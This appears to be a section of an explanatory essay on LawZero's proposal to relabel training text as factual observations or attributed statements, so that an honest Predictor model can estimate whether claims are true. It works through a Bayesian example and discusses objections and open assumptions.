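### Recording who said what

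A more ambitious proposal would relabel nearly the whole corpus. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a system that LawZero, a non-profit laboratory founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, hopes will answer honestly without pursuing goals of its own. Its training text goes through *contextualization*, which turns every passage into one of two kinds of record:

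- A *factual observation* is a direct measurement, the output of code that someone has run, or a proven statement.
- A *communication act* records that a particular person or organisation said something, with the source, place of publication and date.

When in doubt, the process labels text as a communication act. For example, a page from the Flat Earth Society becomes a record that the society made a certain claim in 2025. That record is true whether or not the claim is. The system, called the Predictor, treats the truth of the claim as a hidden variable and estimates its probability from all the records together.

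Suppose an invented company that sells memory courses wrote on its website in 2014, "Humans use ten percent of their brains." The sentence would go through these steps:

1. It isn't a measurement, a computation or a proof, so the contextualization process records that the company published this claim in 2014.
2. A second model, the Explainer, proposes hidden statements that might account for the record. It must include "Humans use ten percent of their brains". It might add "The company profits if people believe this".
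3. The Predictor gives each hidden statement a probability, and training adjusts these probabilities so that they fit the evidence.
4. A user can then ask what the company said or whether the claim is true, and the two questions can have different answers.

The target for the last answer is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that a claim deserves once all the evidence is taken into account. For a single record, the rule is:

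odds after = odds before × P(record | claim true) / P(record | claim false)

Say the claim starts at even odds, and the company would publish it with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false. Publication then raises the odds to 0.8/0.6, or 1.33 to 1, which is a probability of 57%. If a brain scan also shows activity throughout, which has a probability of 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.9 if it is false, the odds fall to 0.015 to 1, and the probability to 1.5%.

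Repetition is harder to handle. If 70 companies had reached the claim independently with these probabilities, their records would multiply the odds to about 560 million to 1, and the scan would hardly matter. If they had all copied one source, the 70 records would count as one, and the probability after the scan would again be 1.5%. Contextualization keeps names and dates that could reveal copying and that an ordinary corpus often loses, but the Predictor still has to infer how the claim spread to get the right answer.

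Bengio and colleagues expect training to favour true claims because they explain more. One fact about the world can account for measurements, arguments and reports in many languages, whereas a false claim conflicts with some of them. This argument is persuasive against the claim that the Earth is flat, but less so against a coherent falsehood, since "this is a popular myth" and "this is true" can both explain why thousands of pages agree. Krestnikov's small networks did not favour true answers over false ones when the errors followed a single rule, though they had neither sources nor measurements.

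Contextualization also deals with some of the earlier obstacles to filtering. "We won last night" becomes a record of who said it and when. A sarcastic remark about the Moon and cheese becomes a true record of what someone wrote. The process must still recognise assertions, because the Explainer only has to include asserted claims as hidden variables. But if it mistakes a joke for an assertion, the Predictor can still predict that the claim is false.

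### Two objections to contextualization

One objection is that treating the truth of "torture is wrong" as a hidden variable seems to assume that moral claims are true or false, which some philosophers deny. Bengio and colleagues reply that everyone can accept that a certain person said it. They similarly turn "Red is the best color" into a report about a speaker. They don't promise that the Predictor will discover moral truths, and their argument for its accuracy covers only claims that have a definite truth value.

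This reply solves the problem for the training text, but it doesn't settle what to tell a user who asks whether torture is wrong. The scheme does better than a filter on unsettled empirical questions. In early 2021, for example, Facebook removed posts claiming that the COVID-19 virus was man-made. Under the scheme, those posts would all stay in the corpus as claims, and the Predictor could revise its estimate of whether they were true when retrained on new evidence.

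Another objection is that outside mathematics and science, nearly everything in a corpus is something that somebody said. If the Predictor is trained on almost no plain factual statements about, say, diets or elections, it may answer factual questions on those subjects with what people say. The reply is that the Explainer must propose "x is true" whenever someone asserts x, so the Predictor learns to estimate the truth of claims in every subject. Scientific measurements provide direct examples of factual statements, and Bengio and colleagues expect the structure of language to help the Predictor apply the distinction between fact and assertion to other subjects.

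They acknowledge that this last step is an assumption that needs testing, and it is the step for which the experiments on warnings are most worrying. The Predictor uses the same words for a claim that somebody made and for the hidden fact, which should help it connect the two. But Slocum and colleagues' models learned plausible claims as facts despite a warning, so the connection might also lead the Predictor to treat a frequent claim as a fact.

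The labelling scheme still requires someone to judge which statements are true. Bengio and colleagues write "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a factual observation, although a web corpus contains it mostly as something people say, and they allow designers to give some scientific statements factual status. Their mathematics treats every factual observation as certain, so if a fabricated measurement enters the corpus as a fact, no amount of contrary evidence can overturn it. They expect such errors to be rare, and recommend quality checks and a Predictor that declines to answer when it is too uncertain.

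### Would the new records be enough without new training?

The experiments on warnings don't refute LawZero's proposal, because they used ordinary training. An ordinary predictor trained on contextualized text would learn to predict the records, and would correctly give the myth a high probability after "The company stated in 2014:". But the corpus seldom contains a record of whether the myth is true, so log loss on the text does little to train the predictor on that question. Bengio and colleagues make the same point about their hidden variables, which ordinary training on the observed statements wouldn't teach the Predictor to estimate.

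The proposal therefore replaces the training objective as well as the text. The new objective must reach its minimum only when the Predictor's answers match the Bayesian posterior. The proposal also aims to avoid starting from an existing language model, which would retain what it had learned from uncontextualized text. A developer who adopted the records but kept ordinary pretraining would have a better-documented corpus but no assurance that the model would distinguish what people say from what is true.

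The paper sets requirements for contextualization and training but gives no finished algorithm for either, and it presents no trained Predictor. Computing the exact posterior over so many statements is infeasible, so any real system would have to approximate it. The accuracy claims hold only in the limit of enough data and computing, and they depend on assumptions about how good the approximation is.

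Some of those assumptions can be tested on a small scale. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking about the same claim both as a fact and as something people say, and checking whether the answers stay consistent when the wording is paraphrased or translated. They also suggest fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualized text with the new objective. Training a second copy on the same text with ordinary log loss would show how much of any improvement comes from the data alone.
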